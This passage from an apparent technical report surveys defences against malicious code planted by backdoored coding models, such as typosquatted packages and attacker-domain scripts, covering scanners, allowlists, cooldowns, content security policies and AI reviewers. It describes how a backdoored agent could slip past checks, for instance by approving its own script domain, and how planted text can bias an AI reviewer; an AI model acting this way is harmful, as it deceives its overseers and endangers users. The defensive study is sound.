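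The substituted package is a valid import, so a general scanner treats `import requets` like any other import. The harmful code is inside the package, which taint analysis of the shop's program would not normally examine. Checks on package names are better suited to catching this insertion.

The added script tag is valid too, so a scanner flags it only if one of its rules covers script addresses. Such a rule might require an integrity hash, a fingerprint that the browser checks the file against before running it. The same requirement can apply to every website, so the scanner's maker could supply the rule. A rule could instead list the domains the shop may load scripts from, but only the shop's own team can write that list.

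### A rule for script domains

In pseudocode, which describes a program's steps in ordinary words, the domain rule could look like this:

```
permitted = ["shop.example", "payments.example"]

for each script tag that the change adds or edits:
    if the tag has no address:
        go on to the next tag
    if the program works out the address only when it runs:
        ask a person to review the tag
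    otherwise:
        domain = the domain a browser would contact for this address
        if domain is not in permitted:
            block the change until a person approves the domain
```

A rule that flags scripts loaded from domains outside a team's approved list would have flagged every page into which BadSeek inserted its script, because no ordinary team would have had Shankar's domain on its list. The rule works even when a reviewer wouldn't find the domain suspicious.

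The rule compares the whole domain because a search for "shop.example" anywhere in the address would also accept a stranger's domain containing that text. The team should keep the list of permitted domains where a coding agent can't edit it without approval. Otherwise, a backdoored agent could add the script and permit its domain in the same change. The rule doesn't cover scripts written directly into the page, which have no address to check.

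The bigger obstacle may be that teams don't write such rules. *Do Developers Use Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools Straight Out of the Box?* (Bennett, Hall and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,003 developers and found that only 204 (20%) used a security scanner, and 54% of those had not configured it. An unconfigured scanner can't contain a list of the shop's own domains, so roughly nine in ten of the developers surveyed could not have had this rule in a security scanner.

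Lipp and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that 77% of 168,214 open-source projects used at least one static analyser. That study probably counted style checkers and general bug finders as well as security scanners, which would explain much of the difference.

### Detection rates on real vulnerabilities

Scanners do well on artificial tests. Lipp and colleagues cite an evaluation in which Infer, a scanner developed by Meta, detected 79% of the flaws in a collection of small programs written for testing. To see whether scanners do as well on real software, they ran six of them on 27 open-source programs, nearly all written in C, that contained a total of 192 known vulnerabilities.

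The results depend heavily on what counts as a detection. A vulnerability may involve several functions, and a scanner might flag only one of them or give the wrong reason. The table shows four ways of scoring the best single tool (an unnamed commercial scanner) and the best combination of tools.

| What counts as detecting a vulnerability | Best single tool | Best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Any warning in at least one affected function | 53% | 70% |
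| A warning of the right general type in at least one | 30% | 43% |
| Any warning in every affected function | 36% | 57% |
| A warning of the right general type in every one | 20% | 31% |

Extra tools also produced many more warnings. Under the most generous scoring, the best combination found 34 more vulnerabilities than the commercial tool alone, but it flagged another 15% of all functions. The programs contained 55,203 functions, so developers would have had to review roughly 240 more functions for each additional vulnerability.

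Some of the tools were at a disadvantage. CodeQL ran for more than two weeks on one set of programs without producing results, so it scored zero on the 59 vulnerabilities in that set. The study used a version of Infer that was four years old at publication, because newer versions would not run on the system the older programs needed.

The scanners did especially badly on flaws in how a program handles input, the type closest to the shop's missing quantity check. They gave the right type of warning for only one of them. (The paper counts 12 such flaws in one place and seven in another.)

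Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison and Evaluation on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Java*, tested seven scanners on 165 known vulnerabilities from 63 Java projects. *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2024) reports that the scanners detected and correctly identified the type of 12.7% of these vulnerabilities.

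### Scanning individual changes

Both of those studies concern complete vulnerabilities. In code review, a scanner checks one change at a time, and the change may contain only part of a flaw. Charoenwet and colleagues therefore tested five free scanners on 815 changes that had each contributed to a vulnerability in a C or C++ project.

Flawfinder did best, with a warning in at least one vulnerable function for 52% of the changes, compared with 46% for CodeQL. When the warning also had to be of the right general type, Flawfinder fell to 38% and CodeQL to 11%. The researchers could identify a vulnerable function in 697 changes, and at least one of the five tools gave a warning in such a function for 541 of them (78%).

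A warning in a vulnerable function may not be about the vulnerability. The researchers compared 400 of the tools' warnings in vulnerable functions with the actual flaws. Only 7% matched both the flaw and the line, another 17% matched one or the other, and 76% were irrelevant. The detection rates of 52% and 78% are therefore probably much too high. A reviewer who investigated an irrelevant warning could find the real flaw nearby, or could decide that the warning was mistaken and move on.

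The study also calculated how much reading a reviewer could save by starting with the functions that had the most warnings per line. Without a scanner, a reviewer would typically read 25% of the changed code before reaching a vulnerable function. CodeQL's warnings cut that by about 13%, to roughly 22%. No reviewers took part, so the estimate assumes that people would follow the suggested order and recognise the flaw when they reached it.

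The scanners missed some flaws even though they had a relevant rule. CodeQL missed a program that fetched and ran outside code over an insecure connection, because its rules for this kind of mistake covered a different library from the one the program used. Other flaws may have no rule at all. *QLCoder* (2025), a paper about generating CodeQL rules automatically, counts 64 types of weakness covered by the queries supplied with CodeQL. The public catalogue of weaknesses has more than 900 entries, although many are variants of one another.

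### Vulnerable code and repaired code

A good scanner should flag vulnerable code and stop flagging it once it is repaired. Tang and colleagues tested this on 10,000 vulnerable and 10,000 repaired samples of C and C++ code from 1,116 projects, dated between 2016 and 2025. They used several versions of CodeQL and Infer and one version of Semgrep, and counted code as flagged vulnerable if a tool raised any relevant alert in the changed files.

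None of the tools could reliably tell vulnerable code from repaired code. Each tool's score is how often it gave more alerts to a random piece of vulnerable code than to a random piece of repaired code, counting ties as half. A perfect tool would score 100%, and guessing would score 50%. The tools scored between 49.5% and 52.6%. Newer versions of CodeQL flagged more of the vulnerable code, but their false alarms on repaired code rose almost as much.

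For example, a 2024 version of CodeQL flagged a possible overflow in a vulnerable version of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic between servers. This counts as a detection, but the warning was unrelated to the vulnerability. CodeQL gave the same warning after the repair, because the programmers had fixed the vulnerability elsewhere and left the flagged line unchanged.

This is a hard test, since a repair often changes only a few lines and any unrelated alert will appear before and after it. A scanner could fail it and still raise more alerts on dangerous changes than on ordinary harmless ones. The repaired code might also contain other real flaws. But the result supports Charoenwet and colleagues' finding that many apparent detections are coincidences.

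The study also found that a scanner can report success without examining all the code. In 79% of cases, Semgrep recorded that it had failed to parse part of a file or had timed out on a rule, yet it reported success on every run. A team that relies on clean results should therefore check these records too.

Updating a scanner can make it miss vulnerabilities it used to detect. Tang and colleagues cite a test of 114 versions of CodeQL on 3,993 known vulnerabilities, in which 21 vulnerabilities that CodeQL had once detected went unreported after a version change.

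The comparative studies used the following tools and code. Their results are not directly comparable, because each study counted detections in its own way.

| Study | Code | Scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Lipp and colleagues | 192 vulnerabilities in 27 C and C++ programs | Flawfinder 2.0.11, Cppcheck 2.3, Infer 0.14.0, CodeChecker 6.12.0, CodeQL 2.1.3, one unnamed commercial tool |
| Li and colleagues | 165 vulnerabilities in 63 Java projects | Seven tools |
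| Charoenwet and colleagues | 815 changes in 92 C and C++ projects | Flawfinder 2.0.19, Cppcheck 2.10, Infer 1.10, CodeChecker 6.22.2, CodeQL 2.13.3 |
| Tang and colleagues | 20,000 vulnerable and repaired cases in C and C++ | CodeQL 2.7.3, 2.20.0 and 2.25.2, Infer 1.1.0, 1.2.0 and 1.3.0, Semgrep 1.161.0 |

Most of this evidence concerns C and C++, where the typical flaw is a mistake in managing memory. The shop's program would more likely be in Python or JavaScript, and its SQL query follows a simpler pattern than most of these flaws, so scanners may well do better on it. But on BaxBench's web applications, Semgrep missed about two thirds of the exploitable programs one model wrote.

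### Code written to poison a model

Rubel and colleagues studied how an attacker could poison a coding model's training data, and tested whether Semgrep would detect the deliberately unsafe files. For each of seven flaws, they took 40 real Python files and made 70 altered copies of each, giving 2,800 files in which unsafe code replaced a safe version. The table shows the results for files with the unsafe code in its plain form.

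| Flaw | Files flagged, as a share of 2,800 | Source of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Too few rounds of password scrambling | 100% | Written or adapted by the researchers |
| Cross-site scripting | About 100% | Written or adapted by the researchers |
| No proper check of a server's certificate | 98% | Supplied with Semgrep |
| Unsafe loading of data from a file | 88% | Supplied with Semgrep |
| Weak encryption mode (ECB) | 85% | Written or adapted by the researchers |
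| SQL injection | 83% | Written or adapted by the researchers |
| Access to files outside a folder | 40% | Written or adapted by the researchers |

(The percentages are approximate, because the counts can include a few unaltered files that matched a rule anyway.)

These rates are far higher than those on real vulnerabilities, mainly because the test was easier. Every file with a given flaw contained nearly the same unsafe code, and the researchers knew what it was when they chose the rules. For five of the seven flaws, they had to add their own rules to those supplied with Semgrep. The results therefore show how well a scanner can work once someone has written a rule for the flaw. A team that used only the supplied rules would probably have done worse.

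The figure for file access is low partly because the rule raises an alert only if a user's input can influence which file the program opens. In many of the files it found no such input, and without it the same code would be harmless.

The files were training data rather than code written by a backdoored model. A model that learned from them successfully would write similar lines, so the results probably also apply to its output. The researchers did not measure how often the rules raised false alarms on safe code.

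Even when a scanner has a suitable rule for a flaw, it often misses the same flaw in rewritten code. Cao and colleagues found this for about a quarter of the real vulnerabilities on which they tested CodeQL. When a developer asks a coding model to fix an alert, the alert may disappear because the model repaired the flaw, or only because it changed the code in a way the scanner doesn't recognise. Someone should check that the flaw is gone before treating the alert as resolved.

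### Why most alarms about rare attacks are false

A team can judge how likely an alarm is to be real from the scanner's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. A high detection rate doesn't guarantee high precision, because precision also depends on how common harmful changes are.

Suppose that one change in 10,000 is harmful, and that a scanner flags 80% of harmful changes and 5% of harmless ones. These numbers are only an illustration, as nobody knows how often backdoored models insert malicious code at work. For every 10,000 changes, the scanner will on average raise 0.8 correct alarms and about 500 false ones. As a formula:

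```
precision = correct alarms / all alarms
          = 0.8 / (0.8 + 499.95)
          = 0.0016
```

So only about one alarm in 626 is real. Better detection would hardly help. The table shows the effect of different improvements to the scanner if harmful changes remain just as rare.

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 1 in 626 |
| 100% | 5% | 1 in 501 |
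| 80% | 1% | 1 in 126 |
| 80% | 0.1% | About 1 in 13 |

Reducing false alarms makes a much larger difference, since almost all alarms come from harmless changes. If a scanner flagged harmful and harmless changes equally often, a flagged change would have the same one in 10,000 chance of being harmful as any other change.

If they worked at the same rate as developers in He and colleagues' company, 50 developers would open about 2,200 pull requests a month. With a 5% false alarm rate, they would get about 110 false alarms a month, or five every working day, and one correct alarm about a planted flaw roughly every five or six months.

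The same scanner could still be worth using against accidental vulnerabilities, because they are much more common. If one change in 20 contained an accidental flaw that the scanner could detect, and the other rates stayed the same, about 46% of its alarms would be correct. Some of the 500 "false" alarms in the first calculation could also point to accidental flaws worth fixing.

The rule for script domains avoids much of this problem, because few changes add a script from a new domain. Suppose 30 of the 10,000 changes do, including the attacker's. The rule then raises 30 alarms, 29 of them false. A reviewer can check each alarm by finding out who owns the domain and who asked for the script, which is easier than working out whether unfamiliar code is dangerous. The main risk is that the reviewer gets used to approving new domains and approves the attacker's too.

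## Checking package names and script addresses

A rule that lists permitted script domains checks only whether someone approved the address, regardless of how the code looks. The same approach works for package names, since `import requets` is dangerous only because nobody on the team chose that package.

### What happens when a program gains a package

Suppose the shop's developer, or a coding agent, asks a package manager to install `requets`. A package manager is a tool that downloads packages and keeps track of them. It works in roughly this order:

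1. It looks up the exact name in a registry, a public catalogue such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can publish there, and neither registry reviews first uploads, according to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*.
2. It chooses a version, usually the newest one that the project's settings allow. It then does the same for every package that this one depends on.
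3. It downloads the files and, in most cases, records the exact versions in a lockfile. The entry often includes a hash, or fingerprint, of each file.
4. It may run install scripts, which are commands that the package's author supplied to finish the installation. They have the same access to files and accounts as the person who started the install.

When a colleague or a build server installs the project later, the package manager reads the lockfile, downloads the same versions and compares their hashes. *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025), a study of seven package managers, lists integrity checks and repeatable builds among the main uses of lockfiles.

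For the shop, the entry might look like this (the version and hash are made up):

```
name:    requets
version: 2.1.0
hash:    sha256-7c1e...
```

Every later install will download the attacker's file and find that its hash matches the one in the lockfile. The match shows that this is the file the developer first installed, but the lockfile doesn't record which package the developer meant to install. Everyone who builds the shop from that lockfile will therefore get the same malicious package.

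A lockfile does help if someone later swaps the file behind an approved name, as long as the package manager rejects files that don't match the recorded hash. Kochan explains in *pnpm 11.4* that earlier versions of pnpm, a JavaScript package manager, could respond to a mismatch by fetching the package again and overwriting the recorded hash. The install now fails instead.

### Harm before review

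Malicious npm packages usually attack through install scripts, which can run before a reviewer sees the new package name. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, examined 6,420 malicious package versions and found that 72% abused install scripts. Most of these used a type of script that runs before npm resolves the package's other dependencies and does its damage even if the installation then fails.

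A malicious package version can do its damage within a few hours. Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* describes an August 2025 attack on Nx, a set of tools for building software. The malicious versions were available for four to five hours, during which thousands of developers had login keys and other credentials stolen. A reviewer who rejected the new version the next morning could not have recovered them.

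Package managers have begun to close this route. Robert notes in a blog post that pnpm stopped running install scripts by default in January 2025, and that npm followed with version 12 in July 2026. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that npm now runs a dependency's install script only if the project allows it. npm also refuses packages from web addresses outside the registry unless the user permits them.

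The approval step has weaknesses. Gooding (2026) writes in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, published by the security company Socket, that npm's approval tool shows the command each script would run, but not which files it would open or whether it would contact a server. Approvals are also stored in `package.json`, which lists the project's dependencies, so a backdoored agent that can edit this file could add a package and approve its script in one change, unless the team requires a person to confirm approvals.

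Blocking install scripts would stop all the harmful code in 21% of Guo and colleagues' malicious packages, because those packages had none anywhere else. Other packages can still do harm when the program imports them, and a developer who has just installed a package will probably run the program within minutes. The new defaults also cover only JavaScript, so they would not affect `requets`.

### Package names that models invent

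Models often name packages that don't exist. In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names. An attacker can register one of these names and wait for a model to suggest it to someone, an attack security researchers call slopsquatting.

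*The Range Shrinks* tested five newer models on the same prompts in April 2026. They invented package names about as often as the commercial models of 2024, and the one open-weight model no longer did worse than the others. All five models invented the same 104 names, and 54 of these differed from a real package's name by a single added, missing or changed character.

How often models invent names also depends heavily on the prompt. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. The models invented names in 0 to 10% of cases on routine requests, but in 40 to 73% on requests written to provoke the mistake.

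The name `requets` is one edit away from `requests`, so it looks like many of the package names that models invent by accident. A developer who notices it will reasonably assume the model made an ordinary mistake, correct the spelling and carry on. The shop is then safe from that package, but the team is still using the backdoored model, and any harm already done to the developer's machine remains.

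A model may suggest a package that contains malware without having been backdoored. At least 23 of the names the five models suggested had belonged to malicious packages that the registries later removed. The models had presumably seen those names in their training data.

A better clue is whether the package exists. In about six months, people registered only 25 of the 2,282 invented names in *The Range Shrinks*, or 1.1%. Installing an accidentally invented name will therefore nearly always fail, whereas an attacker needs a package that installs. A team should investigate a wrong name that installs instead of just correcting it. This clue isn't conclusive either, because an honest model may misspell one real package's name as another's, and *The Range Shrinks* does not count such cases.

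### Allowlists and internal registries

An allowlist of packages blocks `requets` because nobody approved it, whatever it contains. A team can enforce the list by setting every package manager to install only from an internal registry, a private server that holds just the approved packages. Installing `requets` then fails before any of the attacker's code reaches the developer's machine. If the team checks names against the list only when someone opens a pull request, that code may already have run.

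The main drawback is the work of approving packages. Guo and colleagues cite a finding that the average npm package implicitly trusts 79 packages from other people, so approving one package can mean approving dozens. If developers have to wait days for each approval, they will look for ways around the list.

An allowlist can also fail in three ways:

- The person who handles requests may read `requets` as `requests` and approve it. Copying the name from the real package's documentation would avoid this.
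- The package manager may also consult the public registry. An attacker can then publish a package there under the name of one of the company's internal packages, and the package manager may pick the wrong one. To prevent this, pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* recommends tying such packages to a named registry.
- An attacker may take over a package that the team has already approved. The name is still on the list, so the team needs another check on new versions.

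The argument for allowlists is based on how they work, because the researchers who have measured detection rates tested scanners instead. Companies also sell a less strict version. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* promotes the company's own product, which sits between developers and the public registry and holds back suspicious releases until it classifies them as safe. Its effectiveness depends on how well it detects suspicious releases.

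### Warnings about new or similar names

A team without an allowlist can still use a tool that flags unusual package names. The simplest version checks whether the package exists, but it would pass `requets` because the attacker has registered that name. Raj and Sahu combine this check with a second step for names that do exist, using a small statistical model based on ten features of the name and its registry entry.

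Other tools compare a new name with existing ones. A one-letter difference from `requests` is good reason for a warning, but the rule needs to be narrow. PyPI has about 857,000 registered names and npm about 4.2 million, so almost any plausible name is close to an existing one. *The Range Shrinks* found that 81 of the 104 shared invented names were within two edits of a registered package's name, which made the measure nearly useless. Comparing new names only with those of popular packages should cause fewer false alarms, and attackers have the most to gain from imitating popular packages.

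Such a warning also has to stop the installation, because if an agent can see it and continue, the check only adds a line to a log.

### Waiting before using a new release

Many attacks succeed only because people install a release before anyone has examined it. In March 2026 an attacker used a stolen npm account to publish malicious versions of axios, a popular JavaScript package, and gained remote control of machines that installed them. With a waiting period, often called a cooldown, the package manager ignores releases younger than a certain age. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package managers need to cool down*, reports that William Woodruff examined ten such attacks and found that eight had lasted less than a week. A seven-day wait would have avoided most of them.

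Few projects wait that long. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates. Only 135 (9%) had turned on its cooldown in the first ten months, most often with a delay of seven days. All 135 were still using it at the end of the study, which suggests they found the delay tolerable. But Dependabot updates the packages a project already has, so its cooldown would not affect a new package that a model adds.

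A cooldown in the package manager does cover new packages. Robert notes that npm has offered one since February 2026 but leaves it off by default, while pnpm has had a 24-hour wait by default since April. However, according to pnpm's release notes, if pnpm selects a version that is too new, the default setting adds it to a list of exceptions and lets the installation proceed. A team that wants to enforce the wait has to choose the strict setting.

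Cooldowns probably work less well against a backdoored model than Woodruff's count suggests. Someone who trains a model to name `requets` can register that package months before releasing the model, so the package will pass any reasonable waiting period. Attacks on packages like axios are found quickly partly because so many people install those packages, so a malicious package that hardly anyone installs except on one model's advice may go unnoticed for much longer.

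Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that people who wait rely on others to install the release first and discover the harm. If everyone waited a week, the discovery might come a week later. This objection is fair for attacks that are discovered only through their victims, but pnpm names four companies that look for malware in new releases, and their scanners can examine a package that nobody has installed yet.

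Waiting also delays security fixes in harmless packages and can interrupt work. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* describes builds that failed because of `caniuse-lite`, an indirect dependency with a new version almost every day.

### Scanners for malicious packages

Package scanners examine the downloaded package rather than the shop's program. Their main difficulty is that malicious and harmless packages use the same functions. A package that reads the computer's name and contacts a server could be stealing information or reporting a crash.

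Guo and colleagues tested 11 tools, some in several versions, on their 6,420 malicious packages and on 7,288 of the most downloaded npm packages, none of them known to be malicious. The table shows six of the results. The false alarm rates are calculated from the counts and precision figures in the paper.

| Scanner | Method | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntelGuard | Language model that compares code with known malware | 93.8% | 1.5% |
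| GuardDog | Rules for code and package information | 89.9% | 2.5% |
| GENIE | CodeQL queries | 46.1% | 0.1% |
| SocketAI (rebuilt by the researchers) | Language model without examples | 44.4% | 0.7% |
| Packj, reading the code | List of sensitive functions | 98.7% | 86% |
| Packj, running the package | Observation of behaviour | 95.5% | 64% |

Packj has the highest detection rate but is almost useless as an alarm because it flags most popular packages. GENIE raises fewer false alarms but misses over half of the malware, because one of its main rules requires at least three kinds of information to flow to the same server. IntelGuard and SocketAI both ran on GPT-4.1 mini, and Guo and colleagues attribute the 49-point gap between them to how each tool presents evidence to the model. IntelGuard retrieves similar known malware for comparison, while SocketAI prompts the model to judge the code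 without such examples and then to challenge its own conclusions.

The best results here are far better than those of general-purpose scanners on real vulnerabilities. Malware has to do something, such as collect passwords or run a command, whereas a vulnerability may be only a missing check. But the test probably overstates how well the tools work. All the malicious packages had already been caught, and four in five were not disguised. The researchers also used two of the tested tools, GuardDog and OSSGadget, to find the suspicious code that experts then judged, which may have favoured those two tools. An attacker willing to alter a model would probably disguise the package better than most of these attackers did.

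The scanners were also less effective against packages that insert harmful content into web pages, the behaviour most relevant to a checkout page. GuardDog's detection rate fell to 27% for these packages, and IntelGuard's to 62.5%. Datadog, which maintains GuardDog, acknowledges in *Dependency cooldowns* that the tool can detect a malicious package only if it has rules for the signs that the attacker leaves.

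### False alarms in everyday use

A registry has to scan thousands of new packages a day, so even a low false alarm rate can create a lot of work. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports that existing PyPI scanners have false alarm rates of 15% to 30% and that analysts had to inspect more than 4,000 false alerts a week. The paper introduces a competing tool, which creates an incentive to stress the faults of existing ones, but Packj's results show that such rates are possible.

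Two other tools did much better on newly uploaded packages. *MalGuard* (2025) checked all 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI in about five weeks. It flagged 144, and reviewers confirmed that 113 were malicious. Most of the 31 false alarms were test packages, and the rest were pranks. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) checked 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days and averaged 2.48 malicious packages and two false alarms a day. More than half of the alarms were correct in both trials. Neither trial shows how many malicious packages the tools missed, because nobody examined the packages that weren't flagged.

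These alarms are so often correct partly because malware is fairly common among new uploads. The 113 confirmed cases amount to one package in 570, compared with the one harmful change in 10,000 assumed for general-purpose scanners. Malware is probably much rarer among the packages that a company's developers choose, so a larger share of alarms will be false.

There are also far fewer packages to check. *One Detector Fits All* includes a trial at a large software company, which adopted 1,596 packages in 37 days, or about 43 a day. The researchers used a much more sensitive setting, accepting a false alarm rate of up to 10%, yet the security team had only 1.24 false alarms a day to investigate. A company can therefore run a sensitive scanner without many false alarms if it scans only the packages its developers are about to use.

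### Installing in an isolated environment

A team can also assume that some malicious packages will get through and limit what they can reach. The developer or agent can install and run the program in a container or virtual machine, which isolates it from the rest of the computer. If that environment holds no login keys or cloud credentials and can contact only a few approved servers, an install script like the one in the Nx attack would have little to steal and nowhere to send it.

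Isolation is useful mainly because it works before review and doesn't depend on recognising the package as malicious. But it protects only the developer. If `requets` does nothing malicious in the isolated environment and the team then merges it, it will run on the shop's real servers, with access to real orders. Watching for suspicious behaviour during the isolated run is also difficult, and Packj, for example, has a false alarm rate of 64%.

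### Integrity hashes and content security policies

Script tags also need approval, but each visitor's browser fetches its own copy of the script. Browsers therefore offer two protections that work after deployment.

Subresource integrity compares a script with a hash in the page. An approved tag in the shop might look like this:

```
<script src="https://payments.example/pay.js"
        integrity="sha256-Qm4x..."></script>
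```

Helme explains in *Integrity policy monitoring and enforcing the use of SRI* that the browser downloads the file, calculates its hash and refuses to run it if the hash differs from the one specified in the page. This protects the shop's customers if someone breaks into the payment company's server and changes the script.

BadSeek's tag had no hash, so the browser would run whatever file it received. A newer setting called Integrity-Policy lets a site refuse scripts that lack a hash, which would block BadSeek's tag as the model wrote it. Kilic (2025), in *Intent to prototype and ship*, announced the setting for Firefox and noted that Chrome already had it. However, a backdoored model could include the correct hash of the attacker's file, and the browser would then run it. As with the lockfile, the hash proves only that the file is unchanged.

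Requiring a hash would still stop the attacker from showing a colleague a harmless script and later sending customers a different one.

A content security policy deals with approval directly. It is a list of rules that the shop's server sends along with each page:

```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'self' https://payments.example
```

This policy allows scripts only from the shop's own domain and the payment company. When the browser reaches BadSeek's tag, it does not download the script, because the tag's domain, sshh.io, is not allowed. The browser blocks the script even if the developer, the reviewer and every scanner missed the line.

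As with the scanner's list of domains, the team must keep the policy out of the model's reach. It also has to be strict, and three common choices weaken it:

- Many policies contain the setting `unsafe-inline`, which permits scripts written directly into the page. BadSeek's tag would still fail, but a model could write the harmful script into the page instead.
- Some lists include a public hosting service that carries files from many publishers. An attacker who can place a file on that service gets past the list.
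- Some policies approve individual tags with a nonce, a random value that the server adds to each one. If the server adds the nonce to every tag in the page automatically, it will add it to the model's tag too.

### The polyfill.io attack

In 2024, the polyfill.io script, which many websites had chosen to load, became malicious. Willison (2024) describes polyfill.io as a service, originally from the *Financial Times*, that supplied old browsers with features they lacked. Sites used it by adding one script tag.

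cside's *The Polyfill[.]io web supply chain attack* reports that the company Funnull bought the domain in February 2024, and that by June the script was sending some visitors to scam and betting sites. The operators of the websites that loaded it had changed nothing. According to WA SOC's *JavaScript Polyfill Supply Chain Attack* (2024), a Western Australian government advisory, the script was malicious only on certain devices and at certain hours, so someone who checked it from an office computer could easily have found it harmless.

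Estimates of the number of affected sites vary. The best-known figure, more than 100,000, comes from Sansec's *Polyfill supply chain attack hits 100K+ sites* (2024). cside, which sells script monitoring, says the true number was over 490,000 and that Sansec's figure was lower because of a limit on search results. Paganini (2024), in *Polyfill.io Supply Chain Attack*, reports that the security company Censys still found the script's address on 384,773 internet hosts in July, after the registrar had taken the domain offline. Whichever count is right, control of one domain gave its new owner access to visitors of at least 100,000 sites.

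A content security policy would not have helped, because any site that wanted the script would have put polyfill.io on its list of allowed domains. An integrity hash would have blocked the altered file, but the service sent different code to different browsers, so no single hash could match every legitimate version. With BadSeek's tag, a hash may match, but the policy would block the script because its domain isn't on the list. To protect against both attacks, a site needs scripts that don't vary and a short list of allowed domains, or it can copy the scripts to its own server.

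### How many sites have these protections

About a fifth of websites have a content security policy. Web Almanac's *Security*, an annual survey, found one on 21.9% of sites. *10 years of watching the web*, by Report URI, which sells policy monitoring, found one on 170,057 of 819,002 popular sites (20.8%) in June 2026.

Most of those policies would not block BadSeek's tag. The most common ones in the Web Almanac, which make up more than half of the total, only require encrypted connections or prevent other sites from displaying the page inside their own. They don't limit where scripts come from. If these policies are spread evenly across sites, at most about one site in ten has a policy that could stop the tag.

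Report URI found `unsafe-inline` in 46.8% of policies, and the Web Almanac found it in 92%. The Web Almanac's figure appears to cover only policies with rules about scripts, which are probably about half of the total, so the results are compatible. Report URI argues that keeping the setting is often rational, since a site owner who removes it without knowing every script on every page may break the site.

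Integrity hashes are slightly more common. The Web Almanac found them on 25.9% of desktop pages and 23.6% of mobile pages, but a page counted in those figures may have a hash on only one of its scripts. A new small shop has few scripts, so it can write a strict policy in a few minutes without breaking existing features.

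## AI reviewers and tests that run the code

A list of approved packages and domains can't stop the flaw that allows an order for −3 lamps, because it involves no outside package or address, and scanners have no general rule against it. Two other kinds of check don't need anyone to describe the flaw in advance. A second language model can read the change, or a test can run the changed program and record what it does.

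### How an AI reviewer works

An AI reviewer usually starts when someone opens a pull request. Anthropic describes these steps for the reviewer in Claude Code:

1. Several agents read the diff and the code around it in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem.
2. A checking step compares each suspected problem with how the code behaves and discards the mistaken ones.
3. The tool removes duplicates, ranks the remaining problems by severity, and posts each one as a comment on the line concerned.

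With this product, a person still decides whether to approve the change. Other AI reviewers can block a merge, run tests or repair the code themselves. Copilot's reviewer has also worked as an agent since March 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* (2026). In August, GitHub (2026) extended it to bots' pull requests and began giving full reviews to those from Copilot's own coding agent. Duma and colleagues found no visible human participation in 84% of agents' pull requests, so these changes need the review.

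Unlike a rule-based scanner, an AI reviewer can compare a line of code with the purpose of the change. If the description is for a checkout page, the reviewer can object that the request doesn't require a script from an unfamiliar domain, even if nobody has written a rule about script domains.

An AI reviewer's answers can vary between runs, whereas CodeQL gives the same result every time it runs on the same code. In one test in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025), Copilot's reviewer made no comments on a vulnerable JavaScript program the first time and seven the second time. The second request included a short instruction to review the code, which may explain part of the difference. Still, when a scanner's rules cover a flaw, one clean AI review is weaker evidence that the flaw is absent than a clean scan is.

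An AI reviewer also reads text written by whoever made the change. A backdoored coding agent may well have written the description, the comments and any new tests, as well as the flaw. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, treat all of this text as untrusted. For example, if the reviewer reads in a comment that another function has already checked the quantity, it should look for that check in the code.

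Such text could contain instructions for the reviewer. Chen and colleagues prevent their reviewer from running code from the project or fetching anything from the internet in response to instructions in the change, but they acknowledge that planted text could still bias its judgement. The reviewing model could also have a backdoor, as BadSeek's model card illustrates. A team is therefore safer if the model that reviews the code is not the one that wrote it.

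### Independent tests of AI reviewers

The early results were poor. Amro and Alalfi tested the preview of Copilot's reviewer available in February 2025. They opened pull requests containing deliberately vulnerable code from seven collections, which together had hundreds of documented flaws. Copilot made fewer than 20 comments, mostly about spelling and style. On WebGoat, a program that teaches developers about common web vulnerabilities, it reviewed 1,011 of 1,019 files and commented on one typing error.

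A pull request with a thousand files is an unusual test, and a human reviewer would probably have done badly on it too. But Copilot also missed an SQL injection in an example with only nine files. GitHub has since redesigned the product and promises less noise, so these results are weak evidence about the current version.

*SWR-Bench (2025)* tested AI reviewers on real pull requests, and the highest overall F1 score was 19%. F1 combines precision with the detection rate, so at least one of the two was 19% or lower. One tool, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced 1,101 false alarms about how programs worked. The researchers inspected 100 of them and attributed 13 to the model's lack of information about the project's conventions.

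Chen and colleagues ran a more recent test, which also checked whether a reviewer objected for the right reason. In one of their examples, a program let users specify which saved run to open but never checked that the run belonged to their project, so users could read other projects' data. An AI reviewer blocked the change because of an unrelated problem with how the program displayed secrets. A developer who fixed only that problem would not have added the missing check.

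The researchers compared two AI reviewers on 31 vulnerable pull requests. One was CodeRabbit, a commercial product that its maker says has more than 17,000 customers. The other was their own tool, PRGuard, which ran on a DeepSeek model in this comparison. PRGuard first proposes a specific flaw, then uses a separate model call to test that proposal against the project's code.

| Result | Flaws present in the code (17) | Missing checks (14) |
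|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit blocked the change | 15 | 9 |
| CodeRabbit named the real flaw | 13 | 3 |
| PRGuard blocked the change | 13 | 9 |
| PRGuard named the real flaw | 13 | 9 |

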